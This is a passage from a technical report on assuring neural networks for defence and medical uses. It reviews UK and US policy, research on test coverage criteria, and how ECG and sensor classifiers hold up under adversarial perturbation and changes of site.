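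Where AI replaces a person or an older system, developers may argue that the risk is no greater than before. A sonar team, for example, could compare the network's error rate with that of trained operators on the same recordings. Equal error rates would be reassuring in ordinary use but not against an opponent, who might be able to repeatedly exploit a weakness in the network that no operator shares.

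The policy words these requirements as "must", but projects can tailor those they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the policy as in many ways an aiming point, because many supporting tools are unfinished. However, the policy forbids using AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

In a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI. The 2024 text calls for a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026. According to AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool for defence AI projects, the public cannot read Part 2, which contains the risk assessment toolkit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strictly assessors interpret the general requirements.

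In 2026, the Defence AI Centre gave suppliers more practical help by publishing a handbook. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, the handbook treats assurance as a repeated process. It provides templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and system cards, which record risks in the wider system.

In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence (2025) announced the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, it went live in March 2026. The platform assesses performance, reliability, robustness and security, based on requirements such as those in JSP 936 (Soldier Systems Daily, 2025). It can assess up to 100 models at once, as a first screening before the fuller tests needed for deployment.

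### UK safety standards and military aviation

JSP 936 refers developers to two defence standards for safety. One is Def Stan 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), which covers the design integrity of software and other programmable parts. According to JSP 936, this standard addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI.

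Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), covers the safety of the whole product or service. Contractors must identify hazards "from all credible causes", including previously unseen ways new technology might fail. They must also consider cybersecurity where unauthorised electronic interactions, intentional or not, could contribute to a hazard. A misleading sound in the water is a credible cause of a sonar error, even if it does not count as an electronic interaction.

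Def Stan 00-056 does not prescribe methods, so contractors have to justify their choice of tests or proofs in the safety case. The standard is also limited to risks to life, so a missed submarine matters under it only if the error could kill or injure someone, for example through a collision. A classifier could therefore be acceptably safe and still be of little military use. The Ministry of Defence needs other evidence of military usefulness, and its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, calls for evidence of how equipment performs under "operationally-representative conditions".

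Airborne systems have their own regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, which could include a neural network that uses radar to warn of a collision. The notice states that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". It recommends models that stay fixed in service, and conventionally built safety monitors that limit the behaviour of the whole system. It also directs applicants to EASA's guidance and to the joint civil standard still in preparation.

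It makes sense for defence organisations to borrow from civil aviation because its methods for data and training are more developed. In *AI-Based Military Products and Identified Challenges Based on Use Cases Analysis*, De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart examine the difficulties of applying civil learning assurance to military products.

### US Directive 3000.09 and operational testing

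The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires testing to show that these systems "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The systems must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. If a system changes after its initial operational tests, including through machine learning, it must be tested again.

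A requirement to withstand an adaptive opponent is demanding because a fixed set of recordings cannot represent someone who changes tactics after seeing how the system behaves. Testers can come closer by having a team play the opponent and adjust to each result. If the team finds no failure in ten days, testers learn only that ten days of that team's effort was not enough to find one. They cannot derive a failure rate from this, and a better-informed opponent might succeed sooner.

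The directive applies to a sonar or radar classifier that is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, for example by helping it select targets. It does not apply to the same classifier on an unarmed surveillance platform.

Other testing rules are broader. US law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Major programmes must complete these tests before full production. In December 2024 the Department of Defense added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, and in February 2025 it added a guidebook on the developmental tests that come earlier.

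In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's independent office for overseeing operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The law still required testing, but the office had fewer specialists to judge whether a trial was realistic enough.

### Dstl's work on coverage

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research agency, helped develop coverage measures for neural networks. Three of the six researchers who wrote the MC/DC-based criteria for feedforward networks worked there. Sun, Huang and colleagues argue in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that tests should help developers find faults, compare networks and support safety arguments. Dstl scientist James Sharp also co-wrote both papers on TESTRNN, the LSTM testing tool described earlier.

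In their 2019 paper on the tool, Huang and colleagues claim only that assessing the internal structure of an LSTM "helps inform safety and robustness arguments". The paper includes a notice that its contents do not represent the ministry's views or policy.

None of the published experiments used defence sensor data. Sun and colleagues tested networks on public image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and the TESTRNN experiments also used public benchmarks. Public data let other researchers repeat the work, which classified recordings would not. But before citing TESTRNN results in a safety case, a sonar contractor would have to decide which changes to a recording leave the vessel's true class unchanged, then show on real recordings that the tool finds failures relevant to use at sea.

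## Whether higher coverage means fewer remaining failures

A set of tests can activate every neuron in a network without finding a failure, even if the network misclassifies a tenth of its inputs. Suppose a network reads one number, $x$, and has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x)$$

The network outputs "positive" when $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.3, but the correct boundary is 0.5. A developer tests it at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The first test sets $h_1$ to 1 and the second sets $h_2$ to 1, so both neurons pass an activation threshold of 0.5 and neuron coverage is 100%. Both outputs are correct. But $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $x$, so the network is wrong for every input between 0.3 and 0.5, which is one input in ten if inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

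A test at $x = 0.4$ would expose the mistake without raising coverage, so a tool that keeps only tests adding coverage would discard it. Finer criteria help up to a point. If the developer divides each neuron's range from 0 to 1 into ten sections, full coverage requires a test between 0.3 and 0.4, and that test fails. But if the network's boundary were 0.49, a test at 0.42 would cover the relevant section and pass. This criterion also treats each neuron separately. A network with 100 neurons has 1,000 sections but up to $10^{100}$ combinations of them.

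### Why a neuron differs from a branch

Tests at 1 and −1 would also run both branches of a program that mistakenly used 0.3 instead of 0.5. The program is still easier to check than a neural network, because its branches correspond to different required behaviours. An engineer can read the boundary in the code, compare it with the requirement and test values just above and below 0.5. Nothing is required to change when a neuron's output passes a threshold, so the two sides of the threshold need not correspond to different required behaviours.

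Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that program behaviour is largely discrete, so running a new statement exercises a new function. Network behaviour, they argue, is continuous, and its meaning may lie in the whole pattern of neuron outputs.

Even for ordinary software, researchers disagree about whether higher code coverage means better quality. Yan and colleagues treat the link as largely proven, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites work that found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection.

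### Coverage and the number of failures found

The counterexample shows that failures can remain despite high coverage, but only experiments can show how often this happens. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and covers 19 empirical studies of whether such methods work. These studies mostly find that structural coverage correlates weakly with robustness, and that raising coverage does not necessarily reveal more errors. The survey also reports no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage criterion.

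Adding tests never lowers coverage, so coverage will often rise when researchers add failing inputs to a test set, even if coverage has nothing to do with failure. Nine of the studies in the survey enlarged test sets in this way. Five used a fairer design, replacing passing inputs with failing ones so that the test set stayed the same size.

Failing inputs include both adversarial examples and natural inputs that the network misclassifies. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper by Li and colleagues, found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, but very few natural inputs. A tool that searches for adversarial examples may therefore find many failures and reach high coverage without the coverage having helped it find them. According to the survey, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation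 between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs.

*NPC* (2022) found that coverage on two common neuron criteria rose as its experiments added more natural images that the network misclassifies. Adversarial examples had a less regular effect. The result for natural images conflicts with Li's, which may be due to differences in the networks and in how the researchers chose the images. The evidence on natural errors is therefore not all negative.

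Two later studies cover more conditions. The survey reports that one, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), tested coverage criteria on errors among ordinary images and on images from outside the training distribution. Surprise coverage, which measures how unfamiliar an input is to the network, was a better guide to natural errors than neuron-based criteria.

Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) used metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs receive consistent outputs and does not need a correct label for each input. For example, an ECG classifier should not change its rhythm label when the trace is rescaled by 5%. They measured how often networks violated such relations and compared the violation rate with coverage. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but according to the survey these correlations did not hold across different relations, data sets and test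 set sizes. An assessor therefore could not assume that a correlation from one project applies to another.

### Coverage as a target

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested what happens when a tool tries to raise neuron coverage. They modified two standard methods for finding adversarial examples so that the search was also rewarded for activating more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They used eight networks, of which six classify images and two steer a car from camera images.

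They then examined 64 correlations between coverage and each of three properties of a test set:

| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that make the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of the network's answers over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Higher coverage usually brought no clear benefit, and it often came with fewer detected failures and less natural images. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so the search for higher coverage also pushed images towards those classes.

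The result may partly follow from the design, because a search that has to activate neurons as well as fool the network can put less effort into fooling it. But any tool that rewards coverage involves a similar trade-off, so the finding still matters in practice. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless. Huang and colleagues took a similar approach when they initially kept TESTRNN's measures out of its search.

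### Robustness and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. (This Dong did not write the reliability work discussed earlier.) They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave 100 networks in total. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

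One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input must move before the decision can change. Kendall's rank correlation between this score and neuron coverage, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage in a randomly chosen pair has the lower CLEVER score about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. One coverage criterion, strong neuron activation coverage, had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score on small colour images.

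This comparison used the same test images for every network. It suggests that coverage is a poor way to rank networks by robustness, but it does not show what happens when a tester extends the test set for one network. Dong and colleagues examined this by comparing the gain in coverage from adversarial examples with the gain in robustness after retraining on them, and found no positive correlation for any criterion. They suggest that retraining may produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug changes a known part of a program.

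In a study using eight networks and three image collections, Yan and colleagues retrained networks on data sets with steadily increasing coverage, but accuracy under attack did not rise steadily. Coverage-guided tools also tended to make larger and more visible changes to images than gradient attacks did. Some of those images may be invalid tests, just as a program may reasonably fail on input that breaks its stated conditions.

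Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this work with a fourth collection, of satellite images, and a larger network. To test the value of coverage directly, they also divided failing images into those that activated new neurons and those that did not, retrained networks on each kind, and compared the results on 11 measures of quality. None of the measures differed significantly (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487).

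A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that the two kinds of test are equally useful, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. But coverage should have had an advantage in this comparison if it identified the failures most worth fixing. Yang and colleagues also found that gradient methods uncovered significantly more failures than coverage-guided ones, and that retraining with either kind reduced accuracy on undisturbed images.

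### Evidence from sequence models

These results come mainly from image networks. In the survey, 64 studies used the MNIST digits, 48 used CIFAR-10 and 25 used ImageNet. The most common designs were the convolutional families LeNet (50 studies), VGG (44) and ResNet (41). Recurrent networks and transformers were studied much less, and neither appears in the survey's summaries of the 19 empirical studies. The negative findings therefore may not apply to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that reads heart traces.

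RNN-Test, by Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, provides some of the few direct results. Four or fewer inputs were enough to reach 100% neuron coverage on its language model, but testing guided by that measure found no adversarial inputs. The guidance may have failed because all the neurons were soon covered. The result shows that neuron coverage is too weak a criterion for such a network, but it does not rule out criteria designed for LSTMs.

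The same experiments allow a wider comparison. The table shows how often each method produced a changed input (for the language model) or worsened the output (for the other two):

| Network | Random changes | Gradient search | Neuron coverage alone | Hidden state coverage alone | Cell state coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100% | 96% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Spelling corrector | 65% | 74% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
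| Speech recogniser | 41% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 55% |

The measures designed for recurrent networks did better than neuron coverage on all three. But on the speech recogniser, hidden state coverage did no better than random noise, and the gradient search did far better than both. Adding any of the three coverage measures to the gradient search did not change its 90% success rate on speech. The speech test used only 20 recordings, so the difference between 41% and 55% is about three recordings.

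Guo and colleagues also compared coverage values with the performance of the three networks and found weak positive or even negative correlations, but they give no figures. They conclude that testers should not aim simply to raise coverage, though they still consider coverage guidance worth studying because it produces different kinds of change to the input.

TESTRNN's results, described earlier, also suggest that coverage does not reliably indicate how many failures remain. Its two lipophilicity networks had equal coverage but very different failure rates, and targeted mutation raised coverage far more than it raised the number of failures.

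There is even less evidence for transformers. MNCOVER's evaluation compared the failure rates of full test sets with those of sets reduced by removing tests that added no coverage, but it used language tasks. None of these experiments measured how many failures remained in ordinary use after developers had fixed the ones they found.

### Whether coverage finds more varied failures

Advocates reply that coverage should make tests diverse, so a weak correlation with one kind of failure, such as adversarial examples, does not discredit coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) presented neuron coverage as a measure of how comprehensive a test set is. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) developed a criterion that uses the importance of different parts of a network to assess a test set's semantic diversity, meaning how much its inputs vary in content.

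Some experiments support the reply. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020; journal version 2024) compared test sets of equal size. The survey reports that coverage on two neuron criteria rose with the number of classes in the set, especially when that number was small. Coverage also rose sharply in TESTRNN's experiment when the testers used all ten digits instead of one.

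A developer can count classes from the labels, though, without looking inside the network. The labels would show, for example, that a sonar test set contains only tankers. Coverage would add more if it revealed missing variety within a class, such as tankers at unusual speeds. *NCCR* (2025) observed that inputs with the same label activate very similar neurons, so neuron coverage may not be sensitive enough for this purpose. It concluded that blindly trying to raise neuron coverage is unreasonable.

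Coverage-guided tools sometimes find different failures from gradient attacks. Yan and colleagues found that retraining a network against one kind of failure did not protect it against the other. The coverage-guided tools could, for example, rotate or blur images, which the gradient attacks could not. When Yang and colleagues restricted a coverage-guided tool to changes such as brightness and noise, retraining with gradient attacks still did not fix the failures it found. But they also found that failing tests that raised coverage had no advantage over those that did not. The different failures may therefore come from how the tool alters images rather than from the coverage signal.

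*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage may mean only that the test set shares the training set's biases. For the ECG network that learned one hospital's electrical hum, test recordings from that hospital would activate the neurons that respond to the hum and so raise coverage. Recordings without the hum would expose the fault, but they might activate fewer neurons.

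### Surprise adequacy and distribution-aware coverage

Other researchers accept that the early criteria are weak and propose better ones. Surprise adequacy measures how far a network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. Yan and colleagues describe two versions. One estimates how likely such a response was during training, and the other uses distances. A common form of the distance version is

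$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_1) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_1) - a(x_2) \rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of neuron outputs in a chosen layer for the input $x$. Among the training inputs in the class that the network assigns to $x$, $x_1$ is the one whose outputs are closest to $a(x)$. Among the training inputs in all other classes, $x_2$ is the one whose outputs are closest to $a(x_1)$. If the distance from $a(x)$ to $a(x_1)$ is 2 and the distance from $a(x_1)$ to $a(x_2)$ is 4, the surprise is 0.5. If the first distance is 6 instead, the surprise is 1.5, which means that $x$ is further from its assigned class than that class is from its neighbour.

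Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into sections and measures the share that the tests reach. With ten sections between 0 and 2, tests scoring 0.5 and 1.5 would cover two of them, or 20%. The aim is to test inputs that are unfamiliar but still relevant to the task.

Surprise coverage works better than counting neurons on some measures. In the comparison of equal-sized test sets, it rose with the share of adversarial examples, while neuron-based criteria did not. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used it to decide which inputs to check first. The distance version placed failing inputs earlier in the order than neuron criteria or the network's own uncertainty did.

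Other results are less favourable. *NPC* found the distance version insensitive to natural errors. The survey reports that Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) found mutation testing more sensitive to errors in the test set than either neuron coverage or surprise adequacy. In mutation testing, testers make slightly altered copies of a network and count how many the tests can distinguish from the original. Surprise coverage also had only a limited correlation with the number of classes in a test set, so it reflects diversity less than the earlier criteria do.

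Surprise can also fail for the same reason as neuron coverage, because both depend on which features the network has learned to detect. If the ECG network relies on the hum, a recording of atrial fibrillation without the hum may produce neuron outputs much like those for a healthy heart. The surprise score would then be low even though the diagnosis was wrong.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) proposed NLC, a distribution-aware criterion based on how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. They set out eight requirements for a good criterion, and NLC performed strongly in their experiments. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* objects that NLC can break two basic rules, because its coverage can fall when a tester adds a test and can depend on the order of the tests.

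Variance, a standard measure of spread, can break the first rule. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. Adding a third test with an output of 0.5 reduces it to 0.17, although the set now covers more. The critique also questions how Yuan and colleagues decided which test sets were better, because their evidence for NLC depends on that ranking.

Simpler alternatives may be enough for choosing which inputs to label. DeepGini uses only the scores that the network gives to each class and ranks inputs by uncertainty:

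$$u(x) = 1 - \sum_i p_i(x)^2$$

For two classes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a DeepGini value of 0.18, and scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum of 0.5. Weiss and Tonella (2022) found that DeepGini did better overall than coverage-based methods when they considered running time, ranking and retraining together. That conflicts with the ranking result of Wang, Xu and colleagues, so a developer should compare both methods on the actual data. DeepGini can also miss confident wrong answers, because it ranks them near the bottom.

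### Low coverage as a sign of gaps

Low coverage might show where a test set is incomplete, even if high coverage proves little. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this purpose, DNNCov, which reports coverage under six criteria so that engineers can compare them and inspect the network's internal behaviour. The researchers tried the criteria on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

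Low neuron coverage does not always indicate a gap in testing. DeepXplore reports that all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. The remaining neurons might respond only to rare handwriting, or no real digit might push them past the activation threshold. The coverage percentage alone does not show which is the case.

Generating test inputs to fill the gap may not help either. In 2023 Riccio and Tonella found that test generators often produce valid image files that no longer match their labels. A tester who counts every disagreement with the label as a failure would blame the network for errors in the tests.

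The reply is stronger when the measure counts only conditions that the training data have met, as DeepStellar's basic state coverage does. If training recordings made in heavy rain reach certain states and no test does, the developer knows that real inputs can reach those states and can look for similar recordings to test. The developer still has to check whether the missing states matter. This use of coverage is reasonable because it leads to a specific question about the data, but reaching 100% would not show that nothing important is missing.

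### What a coverage figure omits

Coverage does not measure whether the network's answers were right, so the two lipophilicity networks could look equally well tested. A report could also give the number of failures found, but debug testing does not measure how often a network fails in use.

A coverage percentage also gives every condition the same weight. If tests meet 99 of 100 conditions, coverage is 99% whether the missing condition arises in one heart recording in 20 or one in a million.

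Coverage also doesn't measure the severity of failures. A network that confuses two harmless heart rhythms can have the same coverage as one that labels a dangerous rhythm as normal. A fault tree or clinical risk analysis can distinguish these errors, but the forget gate and hidden state don't indicate how much harm an error would do.

Finally, coverage gives no justified point at which to stop testing. A 90% target would mean different things on DeepCruiser's coarse and fine grids, and no formula like the zero-failure bound converts 90% or 100% coverage into a failure rate.

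### An experiment for sequence models

An experiment could test whether higher coverage leaves fewer failures in a sequence model. ECG classifiers would be a practical place to start, because researchers can collect recordings from many patients. The design could work as follows:

1. Collect labelled recordings from ordinary use and set some patients aside for a final operational test.
2. Train several LSTMs and transformers on part of the remaining data, using different random starting weights.
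3. From the rest, build test sets with low, medium and high coverage but the same size and the same mix of rhythms and patient groups. Build others by random choice, surprise and uncertainty.
4. Find each network's failures on each set and retrain it with the same training budget, repeating the retraining several times to allow for chance.
5. Measure the failure rate of every retrained network on the patients set aside at the start.

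Using natural recordings avoids the risk that an artificial change has altered the true diagnosis. Keeping the size and mix constant prevents the effects of a larger set or a wider range of rhythms from being attributed to coverage. The final step measures remaining failures, which counting the failures found during testing cannot do.

The final test would have to be large. Suppose random selection leaves an error rate of 1% and high coverage reduces it to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 35,000 patients for each method if they used separate groups and one recording per patient. They could use fewer patients by running all the networks on the same ones. A navy with 12 submarine recordings could not repeat the experiment, so it would have to rely on results from other signals or from merchant ships.

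If the failure rate fell consistently as coverage rose, and high-coverage sets left fewer failures than random sets of the same size, developers would have evidence for using that coverage criterion on similar networks. If the random sets left no more failures, the extra work of measuring coverage would be hard to justify as a way to improve reliability.

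## Whether small perturbations stand for real operating conditions

Proofs of robustness and most adversarial tests cover small changes to recordings the developer already has. A deployed network receives recordings of new patients, and recordings made with different sensors, in different weather and at different sites. Some researchers treat small perturbations as a useful stand-in for these differences, because a network that errs after a tiny change probably relies on fragile features. Others think the two kinds of change differ so much that resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

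### An ECG certificate and a shift of four milliseconds

Suppose a verifier has certified that the rhythm label of a ten-second ECG, sampled 250 times per second, stays the same under any change of up to $\epsilon = 10$ microvolts at each sample. *SCAR* (2025) gives this value as an example of the limits researchers set in attacks on ECG classifiers.

The steepest part of a heartbeat can rise by 1 millivolt in 20 milliseconds, or 0.05 millivolts per millisecond. If the recorder starts 4 milliseconds later, the trace moves by exactly one sample, and a sample on the upstroke changes by

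$$0.05 \times 4 = 0.2 \text{ millivolts} = 20\,\epsilon$$

A cardiologist would read the same rhythm from the shifted trace, but that trace lies far outside the certified region. The largest shift that stays inside is 0.2 milliseconds, a twentieth of the interval between samples. The smoothing guarantee calculated earlier, with a Euclidean radius of 0.25 millivolts, does not cover the shifted trace either. If the trace has ten heartbeats, each with five samples on the upstroke and five on an equally steep downstroke, the Euclidean distance between the original and shifted traces is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2^2} = 2$ millivolts.

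Other everyday changes are larger still:

| Change | Size in millivolts | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the recorder | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| Shift of 4 milliseconds | 0.2 | 20 |
| Muscle noise | 0.32 | 32 |
| Slow drift from breathing | 0.5 | 50 |

The rounding figure is half a step on the digital scale of a hospital machine tested by Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*. For muscle noise, *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) cites an average amplitude of about 0.32 times that of the ECG. The figure in the table assumes a 1-millivolt signal. Only the rounding falls within the certificate. The network may handle the other three changes well, but the certificate provides no evidence that it does.

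The case for testing with drift is weaker because filters can remove most of it. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a filter that subtracts the slow-moving baseline removed almost all the added drift. *TRACE* (2026) simulated breathing with a 0.2 Hz wave and notes that its own filter, which cuts off frequencies below 0.5 Hz, would normally remove it.

The remaining drift depends on the filter. With that cut-off, a simple first-order filter leaves 0.19 millivolts of a 0.5-millivolt drift. A much steeper fourth-order Butterworth filter leaves 0.013 millivolts, still slightly above the limit. The machine that Hamada and colleagues tested records frequencies down to 0.05 cycles per second, so breathing drift passes through its recorder. Anyone making a robustness claim therefore needs to state whether $\epsilon$ applies before or after filtering.

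### Small changes that mislead ECG classifiers

Very small changes can cause serious errors. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) used smooth perturbations to make a convolutional network misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and, on average, judged that 246.5 still belonged to the same class.

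It is less clear whether such errors arise by chance. In the preprint *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial ECGs are not rare. They added random noise to one of them 1,000 times, smoothed the results, and found that the network misclassified every version. This shows that the region of errors around an adversarial ECG is wide, but not how often ordinary noise would move a normal recording into that region, because the experiment started from an ECG that was already adversarial. The Medical Xpress article *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports the researchers' view that the attack would be difficult for a hacker to carry out on a real device.

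Geometry explains how errors can be close to an input yet almost impossible to reach by chance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. If it errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an input, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each sample, the nearest error lies at a Euclidean distance of

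$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take an ECG classifier of this kind that errs on 1% of copies when $\sigma$ is 0.1 millivolts. The nearest error is 0.23 millivolts away, whereas a typical noisy copy of a trace with 2,500 samples is $0.1 \times \sqrt{2500} = 5$ millivolts away. If the classifier gives every sample equal weight, an attacker needs to change each one by only 0.005 millivolts. Random noise of 0.01 millivolts would almost never have this effect, because it would have to land 23 standard deviations out in one particular direction.

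The decision boundaries of neural networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to the relationship a flat boundary would give between the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in random noise. On that evidence, an attacker is needed to find an error very close to the original image, but the same weakness occasionally causes errors by chance when the noise is much stronger.

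Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, reached a compatible result on an artificial image-classification task. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between classes, where people also found the images hard to classify. Adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, but their number fell by 90% when the search was limited to the kind of inputs the task naturally produces. The errors excluded by this limit still matter for a sonar network facing an opponent, but much less for a heart monitor whose data nobody can alter.

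Ordinary variation in the input can also change a network's output without an attacker. Hamada and colleagues tested a commercially available machine whose neural network their group had developed. The machine uses an ECG with a normal rhythm to estimate the risk that a patient has intermittent atrial fibrillation, and reports one of four risk levels. For each of 149 patients, they compared two recordings made within four minutes. The risk level differed in 76 patients (51%), by two levels in seven of them. When they reanalysed 60 stored recordings, every result stayed the same, so the changes came from the recordings and not from the software.

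They repeated the recording in another 30 people under 11 other conditions. They measured agreement with the first result by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Second recording | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Same conditions, about 15 minutes later | 0.47 |
| Deep breathing, which causes drift | 0.59 |
| Gripping with both hands, which causes muscle noise | 0.55 |
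| Electrical interference | 0.51 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space too high | 0.47 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space too low | 0.33 |

Added noise caused no more disagreement than repeating the test, although with 30 people the estimates are very uncertain (the first ranges from 0.07 to 0.77). A changed level is not necessarily an error, because the patient may have been close to a threshold or the heart's own signal may have changed. Even so, a doctor who acted on the first recording would often have received different advice from one made four minutes later.

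### At new hospitals and on unfamiliar roads

A change of site can affect many more patients than a rare perturbation does. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, at the University of Michigan. The alert used logistic regression, not a neural network. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83.

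In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that read a series of hospital measurements. They developed the models at one Korean hospital, then tested them at a second, in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV, a collection of US intensive care records. Some models used data up to the onset of kidney injury, and others predicted it 72 hours ahead.

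| Model | Hours ahead | AUROC at development hospital | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0 | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| Convolutional network | 0 | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| Transformer | 0 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| LSTM | 72 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional network | 72 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 72 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |

The convolutional network was the best of the three models at the development site but, with data up to onset, the worst in Chuncheon. A hospital there that chose a model by its test score at the development site would have chosen badly. The alarm thresholds transferred even less well. On MIMIC-IV, the 72-hour LSTM correctly raised no alarm for 11.8% of patients without kidney injury, compared with 87.9% at the development site.

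The high scores on MIMIC-IV with data up to onset should be treated with some caution. Patients with kidney injury had to have at least 72 hours of earlier data and the others only 12, so the models may have told the groups apart partly by the length of the record.

Results for ECG networks also vary. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, models that predict death or future atrial fibrillation lost 5% to 20% of their AUROC in outside tests, and the specificity of one fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. Models that diagnose a present condition lost less performance. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* found comparable performance in suburban practices and in hospitals abroad, although each institution used different ECG machines. Performance does not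 always fall at a new site, but a new site is still a reason to test again.

When performance falls, the cause is often hard to isolate. *Deep Learning–Based Electrocardiogram Model (EIANet) to Predict Emergency Department Cardiac Arrest* lists differences in patients, instruments, image formats and preprocessing as possible reasons its model missed more cases at a second hospital. Small perturbations of the original recordings could not have reproduced the difference in patients.

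In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari and colleagues (2022) reshaped the road around recorded vehicle tracks, for example by adding a bend, while keeping the vehicles' motion physically possible. In more than 60% of scenes, they found a change that made leading predictors forecast a path off the road. They also found real places with similar roads, and retraining on the altered scenes reduced off-road forecasts by 30% to 40%. The 60% is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, because they searched for roads that cause failures. But a proof that varies only the recorded positions could not have exposed the problem, because it leaves the road unchanged.

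### Whether one kind of robustness predicts the other

Small perturbations could still be a useful proxy if networks that resist them also perform better in new conditions. Ford and colleagues found such a link for random noise. Training image classifiers on noisy pictures increased the distance to the nearest adversarial error, and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a provable version, in which greater robustness to the smallest adversarial change guarantees greater robustness to random noise. But it warns that, for other natural changes, the distance measures in adversarial research may not match the way inputs vary.

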